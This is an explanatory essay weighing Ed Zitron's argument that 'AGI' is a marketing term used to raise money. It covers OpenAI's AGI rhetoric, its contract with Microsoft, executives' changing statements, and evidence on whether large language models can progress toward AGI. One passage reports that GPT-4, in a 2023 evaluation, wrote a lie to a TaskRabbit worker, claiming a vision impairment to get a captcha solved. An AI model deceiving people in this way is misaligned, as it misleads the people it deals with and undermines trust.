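# Ed Zitron's claim that "AGI" is a marketing term for fundraising

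## What Zitron says about AGI, and what the word means

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, usually means AI that can do the full range of intellectual work that people do. OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, says its mission is to build it. Ed Zitron, an English writer and podcaster, argues that AI executives talk about AGI to win money and press coverage, and that the promise has no technical basis. He also argues that large language models (LLMs), programs that learn from large amounts of text to predict what comes next, will not lead to AGI.

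Zitron wrote for British video games magazines until about 2008, then moved into public relations and founded his own agency, EZPR, in 2013. He started his newsletter, Where's Your Ed At, in 2020, and also hosts the podcast Better Offline. In *The AI Hater's Manifesto* (2026), he says the newsletter has close to 115,000 subscribers and, with the podcast, has become his business. He became interested in OpenAI in November 2023, when the company's board fired its chief executive, Sam Altman, and the staff rallied to Altman's side. In *AI's Biggest Skeptic Sees a Bubble* (2025), an interview with Jon Bateman, Zitron recalls thinking that the staff behaved like a cult, and that he had never seen one form around the iPhone or cloud computing. He looked at the product, found it unimpressive, and then looked for revenue figures, which the companies did not give. In July 2024 The Information, a technology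 news site, reported that OpenAI could lose five billion dollars that year, a figure Zitron found ridiculous. That same month, he attacked the way OpenAI talks about AGI.

### Where the word comes from

The term is older than the companies that now use it, including OpenAI, which was founded in 2015. The Verge (2025) credits the researcher Mark Gubrud with coining it in 1997, for AI systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed." Few people used it at first, but it spread after about 2002, when the AI researcher Shane Legg suggested it to a colleague, Ben Goertzel, as the title for a book on machines with broad abilities, as opposed to programs that only played chess or only read handwriting. Legg later co-founded the AI laboratory DeepMind.

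The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, says companies like OpenAI revived interest in AGI in the 2010s. It says they first used the term as shorthand for machine intelligence that would rival and then surpass people's, and that the term later became "central to their marketing efforts." This history rules out the charge that someone invented the term to sell something, but companies may still have adopted a research term for use in sales.

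Definitions of AGI have multiplied over time. OpenAI's 2018 charter describes it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work." The Columbia Journalism Review, in a 2025 Q&A with the writer Max Read, says the term commonly means a system that can match or exceed humans at any cognitive task. Zitron uses a similar working definition in an early 2025 issue of Where's Your Ed At, describing AGI as a system that is more able than people and can "tackle pretty much any task presented to it."

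A single system could meet one of these definitions and fail another, even though they sound alike. Suppose a program does bookkeeping, coding, legal drafting and customer service better than the people now paid to do them, and that such jobs make up most of the paid work in an economy. Under OpenAI's charter, that program is AGI. But suppose it also plays an unfamiliar board game worse after fifty games than a ten-year-old does after three. Learning a game is a cognitive task, so under the common usage the program is not AGI.

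*The term “AGI” is almost useless at this point* gives a reason why this has become a practical problem. If AI had progressed smoothly from mouse to chimpanzee to human level, a system would have met all the definitions at roughly the same time, and nobody would have needed to choose between them. Progress has been uneven, so some people hold that AGI has already arrived. The writer Robin Sloan, whom Willison (2026) quotes, bases this claim on the word "general", because earlier landmark systems such as AlphaGo each had one purpose and language models turned out to have many. Sloan's test requires only breadth, which is a much lower bar than outperforming people at most paid work.

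### The five-level scale

In July 2024 Bloomberg reported that OpenAI had drawn up a five-level scale to track its progress toward AGI. Level 1 was chatbots, level 2 was "reasoners" with human-level problem solving, and level 3 was agents that can take actions. Level 4 was innovators, which would help with invention, and level 5 was organizations, meaning AI that can do the work of an entire organization. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company was at level 1 and close to reaching level 2.

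Zitron responded the same month in *Put Up Or Shut Up*. He begins with Lattice, a human resources platform that had announced it would give AI "digital workers" their own employee records, goals and managers. Lattice dropped the plan after less than a week of ridicule. Zitron thinks the company made the announcement for attention and had no product behind it. He then interprets OpenAI's scale the same way.

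Zitron objected that nobody at OpenAI had explained what "human-level problem solving" meant or how anyone would measure it. He also held that GPT, the model behind ChatGPT, cannot reason at all because it makes probabilistic guesses at what comes next. The gaps between the levels were so large, he argued, that being on level 1 meant very little, and he compared it to being on the first step to becoming Spider-Man because you are a man. He thought level 3 would take "a level of sentience dependent on entirely new forms of mathematics." He allowed that a more patient reader might see the levels as a framework for future work. He decided against that reading because OpenAI was "tactically leaking" the scale, which felt to him "like a marketing exercise far more than anything resembling innovation."

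He treats a second story from the same weeks as part of the pattern. Reuters had described an OpenAI project code-named Strawberry, earlier known as Q*, which aimed to give models human-like reasoning. The reporters saw a document about the project in May and published their story in July. The document explained what Strawberry was for but not how it would work. Zitron suspected that OpenAI had given it to Reuters for publicity. A publicist might well suspect this, and Zitron says he has media-trained hundreds of people. But it remains a suspicion, because the two-month gap is as consistent with slow reporting as with a planted story.

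Zitron compares OpenAI's promise of reasoning to the "roadmaps" that crypto promoters used to publish, which listed things buyers could expect one day. Bored Ape Yacht Club, a collection of digital images that people traded for large sums, promised a real clubhouse in Miami and a "top secret blockchain game." Zitron argues that Bored Ape Yacht Club was more likely to deliver than OpenAI, because a blockchain game would at least use technology that exists.

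Events went against him on this point fairly quickly. OpenAI released its first reasoning model in September 2024, and by November 2025 Zitron was telling Bateman that Q* "eventually became reasoning models," though he added that it had mattered far less than the leak implied. His remark about sentience has also held up poorly. In his 2026 manifesto, he describes getting an LLM to install a Pokémon modification for Minecraft, complains that it broke other things when he asked it to make a controller work with the menus, and warns that such tools may delete a user's files. A program that installs software and deletes files is taking actions, however badly, and it needed no new mathematics of sentience to do so. None of this answers his complaint that the scale came without any measure of progress from one level to the next.

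*Put Up Or Shut Up* also contains Zitron's most serious accusation. He cites a friend, the Verge reporter Kylie Robison, for the view that Altman cares more about accruing power than about developing AGI, and adds, "I think he's more than aware that OpenAI will likely never do so." If that were true, Altman's talk of AGI would be deceit and not just optimism. Zitron presents this as his opinion, however, and bases it on his view of Altman's record and character, not on a document or a witness.

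Zitron's later writing makes the accusation harder to sustain. In a mid-2025 issue of Where's Your Ed At, he goes through a long podcast conversation between Altman and his brother Jack and concludes that Altman has "only the most tangential understanding of the technology his company is building." Someone who barely understands the technology is poorly placed to know that it will fail, so if Zitron is right about Altman's ignorance, he is less likely to be right about Altman's cynicism.

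### "AGI Will-"

*How To Argue With An AI Booster*, an August 2025 issue of Where's Your Ed At, lists things that boosters say and gives a reply to each. "Booster" is Zitron's word for someone who promotes generative AI, the kind that produces text, images and code, beyond what he thinks the evidence supports. He cuts off the entry on AGI after two words, "AGI Will-", because his first complaint is that boosters always talk about what AI will do.

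Zitron replies that we do not know how thinking works in humans and so cannot extrapolate it to a machine. He says people can re-evaluate things and learn, which LLMs "cannot do and will never do," and that nobody knows how to get to AGI. He then sets two of Altman's statements side by side, one expressing confidence that OpenAI knew how to build AGI and one calling AGI "not a super useful term." He adds that even Meta's chief AI scientist thinks AGI is impossible with models based on the transformer, the design behind today's LLMs. He concludes, "We don't know if AGI is possible, anyone claiming they do is lying."

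Zitron misdates the confident statement to June 2025. It comes from a blog post that Altman published in January, which Slashdot's *OpenAI Now Knows How To Build AGI, Says Altman* reported at the time. Altman therefore took about seven months to cool on the term, not two. The contrast still holds, though it is slightly less striking.

A larger gap in the reasoning is that engineers have often matched a natural ability without first understanding how nature does it, so ignorance about human thought does not settle what a machine can do. That ignorance also makes the word "never" hard to justify. And a person who wrongly claims to know that AGI is possible may be lying or may just be wrong. The passage's best point is its most modest one, that nobody has shown a route to AGI. Bateman, who disagrees with Zitron about the usefulness of ChatGPT, concedes something similar in their interview, saying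 that the basic science had already shown a moon landing was possible when the United States set out to attempt one, and that AGI has no such confirmation.

### Who called AGI a marketing term

By 2026 Zitron was making the case more harshly. The Newcomer Podcast's *Ed Zitron Unfiltered* (2026) describes him as arguing that OpenAI and Anthropic, its closest rival, are running a deliberate con. In February he appeared on *The AI Skeptics* (2026), an episode of the podcast The Last Invention that sorts doubters into three camps. One is called "AI Is Grift." Another holds that LLMs cannot reach AGI without new ideas, and the third holds that AI is powerful but institutions will adopt it slowly.

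The popular claim that AGI is a marketing term for fundraising is a paraphrase of Zitron, and the closest quotation also comes from that episode. Speaking about AI as a whole, he said that "AI is a marketing term and it doesn't mean anything," except something related to "whatever we can raise investment dollars for." The wording comes from a hostile review of his appearance, Things I Know Nothing About's *AI's Loudest Critic Argues with His Soul, Not His Brain*, which objects that artificial intelligence has been a defined research field since 1956. That is a fair answer to his remark about AI, but it would be a weaker answer to the same remark about AGI, because definitions of AGI differ so widely.

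Others have also called AGI a marketing term. In early 2023, months before Zitron took any interest in OpenAI, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa of Bentley University wrote that AGI was "not a scientific concept, it's a sci-fi marketing ploy." Futurism quoted him in an article on the reaction to a Sam Altman blog post about AGI.

AI executives have since used the phrase themselves. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, has "always thought of it as a marketing term," according to Briefly's *AI companies are sick of their favorite buzzword*, a repost of a Verge story. Altman used the words "irrelevant marketing term" on a podcast in 2026, according to Hermes (2026), *OpenAI Declares the AGI Era*. The blog post contrasts his remark with an announcement a few days later by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, that the era of AGI had begun. But Amodei and Altman object only to the label and think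 the capability behind it is real and growing, while Zitron thinks there is nothing behind it.

### Four claims in one

Zitron tends to make several claims about AGI in the same breath, and they need separating, because different evidence bears on each.

One of Zitron's objections is that the word "AGI" is vague. In early 2025 he complained that the New York Times columnist Kevin Roose had predicted AGI within two years without being able to define it or say what it does. The rival definitions support this objection, and so, in a way, do Altman and Amodei. Vagueness is a defect in a word, but a vague word can still refer to something real, as "adult" does even though nobody can name the day on which a child becomes one.

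Zitron also claims that talk of AGI helps companies raise money. In the same piece he observes that the people who say AGI is near are the ones most likely to benefit "from the idea (and not necessarily the reality)" of it. This claim is about the effects of such talk, so it can be checked against contracts and investors' decisions, whether or not the speakers are sincere. Zitron blurs the distinction between effect and intent when he treats the warnings of Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate who left Google to speak freely about the dangers of AI, as advertising, on the grounds that a frightening product looks like a powerful one. Hinton's warnings may well raise a company's valuation without his meaning them to.

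The claim that the people who talk about AGI do not believe in it is much harder to establish. In his reply to Roose, Zitron concedes that those who peddle optimism "may truly believe these things," though he cannot see how anyone rationally could. Internal OpenAI emails from 2017, in which Altman, Elon Musk and the researcher Ilya Sutskever privately discussed their fears about AGI, are some evidence against the claim. The host of The Last Invention put these emails to Zitron, who, according to Things I Know Nothing About, dismissed the writers as "bloviating rich guys" and offered no other explanation of why they would have written such things to one another. The emails show what three people thought in 2017, before the largest sums were at stake, and do not establish what any of them believes now.

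Finally, Zitron makes the technical claim that LLMs cannot get to AGI. Whether that is true does not depend on whether the word is vague, the pitch is lucrative or the executives are sincere. To conclude that these companies cannot build AGI, Zitron also needs to show that they are not pursuing another approach. When Bateman suggested that so much money might pay for a different kind of breakthrough, Zitron said he had seen no sign that the companies were working on anything other than large language models.

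## How talk of AGI has helped raise money

Sam Altman has publicly explained how the prospect of AGI took the place of a business plan at OpenAI. In the spring of 2019, the journalist Connie Loizos interviewed him at an event held by StrictlyVC, a venture capital newsletter, and asked how the company would make money. Merchant (2024) reproduces his answer in *AI Generated Business*, a report for the AI Now Institute. Altman said OpenAI had never made any revenue and had "no idea how we may one day generate revenue." He said it had given investors a "soft promise" that once it had built a generally intelligent system, it would ask the system to "figure out a way to generate an investment return for you." When the audience laughed, Altman said that was all right, but that "it is what I actually believe is gonna happen."

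AGI was the only source of profit Altman could name, which strongly supports Zitron's claim that talk of AGI raises money. An investor could accept the promise without thinking AGI is likely. Suppose a company's ordinary products would make it worth $10 billion, and an investor gives it a 1 percent chance of building a machine worth $10 trillion. That chance adds $100 billion to what the investor thinks the company is worth, ten times as much as the products do. The vagueness of the word "AGI" also helps, because nobody can say what AGI would be worth or when a company has failed to build it.

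OpenAI referred to AGI when it raised money in 2019. In March it set up a "capped-profit" company, which could take investors' money but limited their returns, and said it would need billions of dollars for computing power and staff. It warned investors in that company to think of their money as something like a donation, because it was hard to know what role money would play after AGI. In July Microsoft invested $1 billion, and OpenAI put "beneficial AGI" in the headline of its announcement. In the text, OpenAI compared AGI to a tool with "the skills of Curie, Turing, and Bach." It also conceded that the obvious way to cover costs was to build a product, but said this would change its focus. It would instead license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to Microsoft.

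### The AGI clause

Microsoft's licence covered only "pre-AGI" technology, and OpenAI's board would decide when the company had reached AGI. In principle, the board could deny Microsoft, OpenAI's largest backer, access to the company's most valuable technology by voting that it was AGI, even though the term was poorly defined.

OpenAI and Microsoft later agreed on a test for AGI. *The Myth of AGI* (Hanna and Bender, 2025) cites a leaked agreement under which a system would qualify if it could generate $100 billion in profit, regardless of how intelligent it was. The threshold favoured Microsoft, because OpenAI was losing money and could not meet it just by announcing that it had built AGI.

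The clause partly supports Zitron's claim. Defining AGI in dollars is good evidence that the word had moved far from its scientific meaning. But if the two companies had thought AGI was an empty slogan, OpenAI would have had little reason to hold back the rights to it, and Microsoft little reason to bargain over them. Contracts also cover unlikely events, so this suggests at most that both companies thought AGI was possible.

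In October 2025 OpenAI and Microsoft announced new terms. A panel of independent experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI, and Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's models would run until 2032 and include models built after AGI. Microsoft gained most from these changes, because OpenAI could no longer end Microsoft's access by declaring AGI. OpenAI gained more freedom to buy computing power elsewhere.

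The companies revised the agreement again in April 2026. That September, a reporter asked OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, whether the company was formally declaring that it had achieved AGI. Brockman replied that the term was no longer a contractual trigger and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept." Siegler (2026) quotes the exchange in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* and concludes that AGI has become a marketing term, which OpenAI can now use without contractual consequences. The end of the trigger suited both companies, because an AGI announcement would no longer threaten Microsoft or start a dispute over rights.

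### More careful versions of the argument

Merchant, a technology journalist, reviews OpenAI's announcements from 2015 onwards and finds that the term AGI appears most often at "crucial junctures in the company's fundraising history," or when OpenAI wants to remind the press of what is at stake. The company wrote of "human-level AI" at its launch in 2015 and of "safe AI" in 2016. AGI became central in its charter of April 2018. OpenAI then set up its capped-profit company and made its deal with Microsoft in 2019.

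In February 2019, between the charter and the Microsoft deal, OpenAI announced a text generator called GPT-2. It declined to release the full version because of the possible dangers, but let reporters try it. Merchant treats the episode as publicity and says it drew more interest than any OpenAI news since the founding. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman*, Altman said he regretted some of the language and could see why people took it for hype and fear-mongering, though he insisted that nobody had intended that.

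The timing loosely fits Merchant's claim. He chose the announcements himself and did not count how often "AGI" appeared in each. He writes that the charter came "just before" the restructuring, but it came eleven months earlier. OpenAI does not mention AGI in the passages he quotes from the launches of the image generator DALL-E and of ChatGPT, and it refers only to "artificial intelligence" in its February 2018 appeal to a wider group of funders.

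The need for money and the talk of AGI may also both come from the ambition to build it. OpenAI says its leaders realised in early 2017 that building AGI would take enormous computing power, and so "billions of dollars per year." If that is right, one would expect the two to appear together even if nobody was using the term to attract investors. However, OpenAI published this account in March 2024, when Elon Musk was suing the company, and it had a strong reason to present the change in its structure as necessary.

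Zitron has also called "AI" itself a marketing term. Merchant notes that John McCarthy, who coined "artificial intelligence," said in a 1973 debate that he did so while "trying to get money for a summer study in 1956." Zitron was therefore closer to the truth about the term's origin than the critic who replied by citing the field's long history. But real research followed, so a term first used to raise money can still refer to something real.

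Merchant's version is stronger than Zitron's because it does not require anyone to be lying. He sees no reason to doubt that Altman was answering earnestly in 2019. He calls it "immaterial" whether OpenAI's founders believe in the risks they describe, and adds that many clearly do. Talk of an all-powerful machine appeals to managers who want to save on labour, whatever the speaker believes.

Hanna and Bender, a sociologist and a linguist who host a podcast about AI hype, call AGI "a vague signifier" for a technology that will somehow bring endless abundance. They say the term helps technology companies take in billions in capital and, "more alarmingly, public spending." They also connect promises of AGI to a ten-year moratorium on state regulation of AI, which the US House of Representatives passed in 2025.

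The best example for Zitron's claim is Stargate, a huge programme of data centre construction for OpenAI. Donald Trump announced it at a press conference in January 2025, where Masayoshi Son, head of the investment company SoftBank and one of the project's funders, said AGI was coming "very, very soon." His remark shows that a very large investor gave AGI as a reason for the project, but not that OpenAI persuaded him to invest.

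The essay's evidence about governments is weaker. Hanna and Bender do not name any sum that a government spent because of AGI. They mention the governor of California's hopes of easing traffic and homelessness, but those hopes concerned AI in general, so the example shows little about the effect of the word "AGI".

### What Altman, Brockman and Huang have said

Zitron's case for insincerity relies heavily on changes in Altman's statements. In January 2025, the month Stargate was announced, Altman published a blog post that expressed confidence about knowing how to build AGI. OpenAI was worried at the time that its revenue might not keep up with its purchases of computing power, Altman recalled on a podcast in 2026, according to *Altman复盘OpenAI最艰难一年*, a Chinese news report by 龙.

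Sam Altman played down the term "AGI" in August 2025, telling CNBC just after OpenAI released GPT-5 that rapid advances had made the concept harder to define (Newsio, *Sam Altman now says AGI, or human-level AI, is ‘not a super…’*, 2025). *AGI talk is out in Silicon Valley’s latest vibe shift* (Goldman, 2025) described a general retreat from the word. Yet a month after his CNBC remarks, Altman was predicting that AI would surpass human intelligence by 2030 (Quiroz-Gutierrez, *Sam Altman thinks AI will surpass human intelligence by 2030*, 2025).

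Altman soon used the term again, suggesting on the Big Technology Podcast that AGI might already have "whooshed by," according to Windows Central. He told Forbes that "we basically have built AGI, or very close to it," and a few days later said he had meant this as "a spiritual statement, not a literal one." techyes' *Sam Altman kinda-sorta-almost declares AGI*, a copy of a Verge item, reports that he also thought AGI still needed "a lot of medium-sized breakthroughs." In July 2026 he said AGI was very close. By August, according to *Manifesting the End of Tech Bro Manifestos* (2026), an episode of Hanna and Bender's podcast Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000, he was saying that we are already in "the Singularity," a term for runaway technological change driven by machines.

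OpenAI's clearest declaration that AGI had arrived came from Brockman. When the company released its GPT-6 Astra model on September 3, 2026, he ended a briefing for reporters with the words "Welcome to the AGI era" (Fried, 2026, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*). He left readers to decide whether Astra qualified, but said, "I think we're there" (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived*). This was a personal opinion, and *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (Horne, 2026) noted that OpenAI was not officially calling the model AGI. Some critics took the announcement as a sign of trouble, including Monroe (2026), who detected "a strong whiff of desperation" in *The AGI Inquisition*. That article calls AGI a "meta marketing term," though it credits the line about a new age to Altman rather than Brockman.

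Zitron thinks a chief executive who claims to know how to build something and then calls its name unhelpful is a salesman changing his pitch. That suspicion is fair, but there are other explanations. Altman may have meant what he said about definitions. The contract with Microsoft also gave OpenAI's executives a reason to keep the term vague while a formal declaration could still affect the two companies' rights, and Brockman spoke only after that reason had gone. The models also improved a great deal between January 2025 and September 2026, so someone with a fixed standard could honestly have said that AGI was still to come at the start of that period and that it had arrived by the end.

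Salesmanship is also too easy an explanation, because it fits whatever Altman says. His saying that AGI is near can be explained as a way to attract investors, and his calling the term useless as a way to lower expectations. Zitron has not produced a private message in which Altman doubted what he was telling investors, which would be better evidence.

When an analyst asked about AGI on an earnings call on August 26, 2026, Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, said that for many tasks "we've already achieved AGI," but that such milestones were "kind of senseless at this point." He said what mattered was that AI was doing useful work at a profit and that more computing power would mean more profit. Eleven days later he wrote on X, "AGI has arrived." In the same post, which Duprey (2026) reproduces in full in *Jensen Huang Declares “AGI Has Arrived”*, he said that OpenAI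 trained Astra on more than 100,000 Nvidia processors and that 400,000 more would come online next.

It was Huang's second such declaration of the year, after one in March, when he pointed to the popularity of OpenClaw, an AI agent. TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs* concludes that both times he sounded as if he was trying to sell more chips. The post reads like an advertisement, but it is weak evidence for the fundraising claim, because Huang promoted AGI to the general public but played it down to investors. Nvidia had just reported $96 billion in quarterly revenue and did not need to raise money. Its customers do, and they spend some of what they raise on Nvidia's chips.

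### Whether they believe it

The term AGI did not always help people raise money. In the 1990s, when funding for AI was scarce, a small group of researchers at the edge of the field used it to describe their goal. Ben Goertzel, who helped to popularise the term, recalls that if you talked about building thinking machines, "people thought you were a nutcase." Musser recounts this history in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* and says that business leaders later "co-opted" the term, which has since steered trillions of dollars in investment. The early researchers pursued AGI even though it was bad for their careers, but that does not tell us much about the executives who took up the goal once it was profitable.

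The evidence about Altman is better. In February 2015, ten months before OpenAI launched, he wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity." In May he emailed Musk that almost certainly nothing could stop humanity from developing AI, and that it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first." He proposed that they start a laboratory. The founders discuss advanced AI as a real prospect in emails from 2015 to 2017, which OpenAI and the courts have since made public.

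Private messages are usually better evidence of belief than press releases. Altman may have believed every word of his email to Musk, but it was also a pitch. Musk was very rich and had publicly called AI "our biggest existential threat" the year before. Altman told him that what he feared was coming and that they could do something about it. Musk became OpenAI's most important early donor.

The emails also show that the founders thought about publicity. In November 2015 Musk advised pitching the launch announcement to the general public, because he saw a lot of value in "having the public root for us to succeed," and suggested a longer, more technical version for recruits. Such concern for image is common among people who believe in what they are doing. Merchant, however, suspects that OpenAI was never the altruistic venture it claimed to be. He thinks Musk wanted to hold back Google and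 Altman wanted a way into Musk's circle.

Zitron's only known answer to the 2017 emails is the insult he gave on The Last Invention. A better answer would have been that people hoping to raise billions of dollars have good reason to convince themselves first.

Altman says he wanted to run an AGI research laboratory. He told Stratechery that OpenAI began with no product and no business model, planned to publish papers, and raised money after learning that better results required much larger computers. This agrees with what he told the StrictlyVC audience in 2019, which makes it less likely that he has since come to remember his motives too kindly. He admitted then that he had no idea how to make money, which was a risky thing to say. A nonprofit laboratory was also a strange choice for someone whose main aim was to get rich, and Altman says he would set the company up differently if he could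 start again.

Some of the critics' own observations also suggest that people at OpenAI believed in AGI. Hanna and Bender mention that Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, led chants of "Feel the AGI!" in front of colleagues at the office. Zitron's first impression of the staff in 2023 was that they behaved like a cult, and members of a cult generally believe in it. Both remarks are meant to be unflattering and may well point to poor judgment, but they do not suggest deliberate fraud.

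People can sincerely believe a claim and profit from it. A drug company's founder may believe in a new medicine and also need investors to believe in it, and the sales pitch will be the same whether or not the medicine works. The financial motive is a good reason to give the founder's word less weight and ask for trial results, but not to conclude that the medicine fails. Similarly, the money at stake is a reason not to believe that AGI is near just because Altman says so, but it has no bearing on what a language model can learn to do.

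Zitron also has a financial interest in the debate, which doesn't make him wrong about AGI any more than it would anyone else. His newsletter and podcast depend on an audience that wants to hear that AI is a bubble. Things I Know Nothing About also cites a 2025 WIRED profile and notes that his public relations firm has had AI companies as clients, so he has earned money from both sides.

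## Whether large language models can lead to AGI

Zitron developed his technical case against large language models in the spring of 2024. In a March newsletter, he asked whether AI had already peaked. His "peak AI" argument rested on four problems he considered intractable: the models' false outputs (hallucinations) and their growing need for training data, energy and computing power. He also made a business case against the models, and The Argument's *AI's biggest critic has lost the plot* notes that his coverage that year often quoted companies admitting they were not really using AI yet. In August 2025 he added that agents "don't work at all" and that nobody knows how human thinking works.

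Together, these statements form an argument that progress in LLMs will stop well below AGI. According to this argument, an LLM produces text by guessing a probable continuation, which is not reasoning. Because it only guesses, it will always produce some falsehoods, so nobody can trust it with serious work. Its makers can improve it only by giving it more data, energy and computing power, which are running short.

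LLMs do produce text by picking probable continuations, but this alone does not establish a limit on what they can do.

### Guessing and reasoning

In the first stage of training, an LLM processes a huge amount of text, and the training software adjusts the model to give a higher probability to whatever word actually comes next. In 2021 Emily Bender and her co-authors called such systems "stochastic parrots," but some words are hard to predict by mimicry. For example, a program is much better at predicting the next move in the record of a chess game between strong players if it can tell good moves from bad ones. The goal of predicting text therefore does not limit how capable a model can become, though it does not guarantee ability either, because a model can predict much of the text by memorising common phrases.

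Reinforcement learning, a later stage of training, aims to raise the expected score of the model's own answers, whereas the first stage trains the model to predict the next word in existing text. Developers give the model a problem whose answer a program can check. The model writes many attempts, the program scores them, and the training software makes the steps in the successful attempts more likely. The model still picks one word after another from a list of probabilities, but those probabilities now reflect what tends to lead to a right answer more than what a person would probably write.

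Reasoning models also write out intermediate steps before they answer. To multiply 17 by 24, a model might write that 17 × 20 is 340 and 17 × 4 is 68, then add them to get 408. The model uses the lines it has already written to predict the next one, so it can use more computation on harder problems by writing more steps.

Zitron found a good example of how much tool use has changed. In 2023 the press reported that GPT-4 had hired a worker on TaskRabbit, an odd-job website, to solve a captcha, and had lied about being a robot. Zitron read the evaluators' own account and found that a researcher had operated the website and copied the model's words into the chat. GPT-4 did write the lie, a claim that it had a vision impairment, but Zitron was right that the coverage made it sound far more independent than it was. In today's agents, software does the researcher's job. The model writes a command,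 a program runs it and returns the result, and the model uses that result to write its next command. If a command fails, the model gets the error message and can try something else.

This is a partial answer to Zitron's objection that "probabilistic models are a horrible means of taking precise actions." A model that guesses at a long sum will often get it wrong, but one that writes and runs the right line of code will get an exact answer. In 2025, Zitron cited some evidence for his view, research by the software company Salesforce in which agents completed about 58 percent of single-step tasks and 35 percent of multi-step tasks. The research shows that agents were unreliable at the time, which doesn't mean they had to stay that way.

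### Whether false outputs set a limit

Zitron may well be right that nobody will ever eliminate false outputs. People make mistakes too, and organisations cope by checking their work. An error-prone system can still do very difficult things if something else catches its errors, as happened in November 2026 with the most famous open problem in mathematics.

The Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, concerns how the prime numbers are spread. The computer scientist Aaronson (2026) explains it in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* as a claim about counting primes. If each whole number x had a 1/ln(x) chance of being prime, adding up those chances would give an estimate of how many primes there are up to any number n. According to the hypothesis, this estimate is never wrong by much more than √n. For example, there are about 38 billion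 primes below a trillion, and the estimate can be off by only about a million.

On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had made with Claude, the company's LLM. The proof is 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The next day, the people who maintain Lean and its main mathematical library certified the proof. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that dozens of people compiled the code, and that two independent tools confirmed it proves exactly the library's statement of the hypothesis. Several separate checkers, some written in different programming languages, then accepted the proof, which guards against a bug in any one of them.

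Claude can make a false step in a proof, just as it can give a false date, but Lean rejects false steps. Aaronson notes that nobody has had to retract an AI result with a Lean certificate, while several without one have been withdrawn. So the model's unreliability did not stop it from contributing to a proof that mathematicians had failed to find for more than 160 years.

The proof is also a problem for the claim that guessing is not reasoning. If Zitron reserves the word "reasoning" for what people do, then a system can help prove the Riemann hypothesis without reasoning, and we can no longer infer much about what it cannot do from its lack of reasoning. The proof also didn't require anyone to work out how people think first. In August 2025, Zitron responded to the suggestion that AI would do scientific research with "No it won't." Mathematics is not a laboratory science, but his answer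 now looks much too confident.

Claude had expert help with the claimed Riemann proof. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, cites a Quanta Magazine report that contrasts Alpöge's months of repeated, expert-guided work with OpenAI's October release of 377 mathematical results, most of which came from a single prompt. There is also no paper that a person could read, because written versions of the proof ran to more than 250,000 pages. Someone who thinks AGI must explain its ideas to people could reasonably say that Claude has not done so yet.

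*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who says people had named this problem in advance as the warning sign more often than any other. He argues that sceptics therefore can't dismiss the proof, as they reasonably could earlier results, by saying that AI companies picked problems that happened to suit their machines and publicised those. A week earlier, forecasters had expected a proof in 2035. Yudkowsky thinks the same methods should make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test." The main limit of the example is that many tasks can't be tested this way. A legal strategy or a marketing plan has no equivalent of Lean, so a person has to judge whether it is any good.

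### Data, energy and computing power

Zitron's claim that better models need ever more resources is better supported. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), by Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI, found that a model's prediction error fell roughly in proportion to C^−0.05, where C is the computing power used in training. Ten times the computing power therefore cuts the error by only about 11 percent. Returns had already been diminishing for years when Zitron wrote in August 2025 that the models had "clearly hit a wall." Diminishing returns make progress expensive, but progress stops only if spending stops growing and nobody finds a more efficient method.

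Developers did find other methods. In March 2025 Benjamin Todd, who writes about AGI, argued that four sources of progress would keep working through 2028: the initial training on text, reinforcement learning, giving models more computation while they answer, and better software around agents. In October 2026, Todd (2026) concluded in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that all four had kept working so far. Reinforcement learning also eases the shortage of data, because the model writes its own attempts and developers need only problems and a way to score the answers. This works best in mathematics and programming, where answers are easy to score.

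Energy and computing power remain scarce, though Zitron now writes more about whether the industry can pay for them than whether it can get them. In *AI Is Slowing Down* (June 2026), he cites a count of 190 gigawatts of planned data centres and asks where the money will come from. If he is right that it will not come, progress could slow sharply. The cause would be financial, however, and the same models might still improve later or under other owners.

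### Forecasts and results

Zitron has said several times that large language models have stopped improving. Luu (2026), in *Ed Zitron's AI prediction track record*, quotes him saying in December 2024 that generative AI products had been "trapped in amber for over a year," and in January 2026 that models were "basically the same as they were a year ago." A good way to check such statements is to test successive models on the same kind of task.

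The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, tests AI agents on real projects that freelancers had been paid to do, in fields such as architecture, game development and video animation. An agent's score is the share of projects on which human judges rate its work at least as good as the professional's. The best agent at launch scored 2.5 percent, so Zitron's statement two months earlier that agents did not work at all was close to the truth by this measure. In November 2026 Anthropic reported a score of 41.3 percent for its new model, Claude Fable 5.2, and about 21 percent for both its Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

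METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures progress by how long the tasks that models can do take skilled people. It times people on a set of tasks, most of them in software, and runs AI agents on the same tasks. It then fits a curve to the results to estimate each model's "time horizon," the task length at which the model has a 50 percent chance of success. In March 2025 the best horizon was about an hour. On November 20, 2026, METR reported that public models reached up to 27 hours and that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. The later figure comes from new, harder tasks, so the comparison is not exact, but the change in tasks is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

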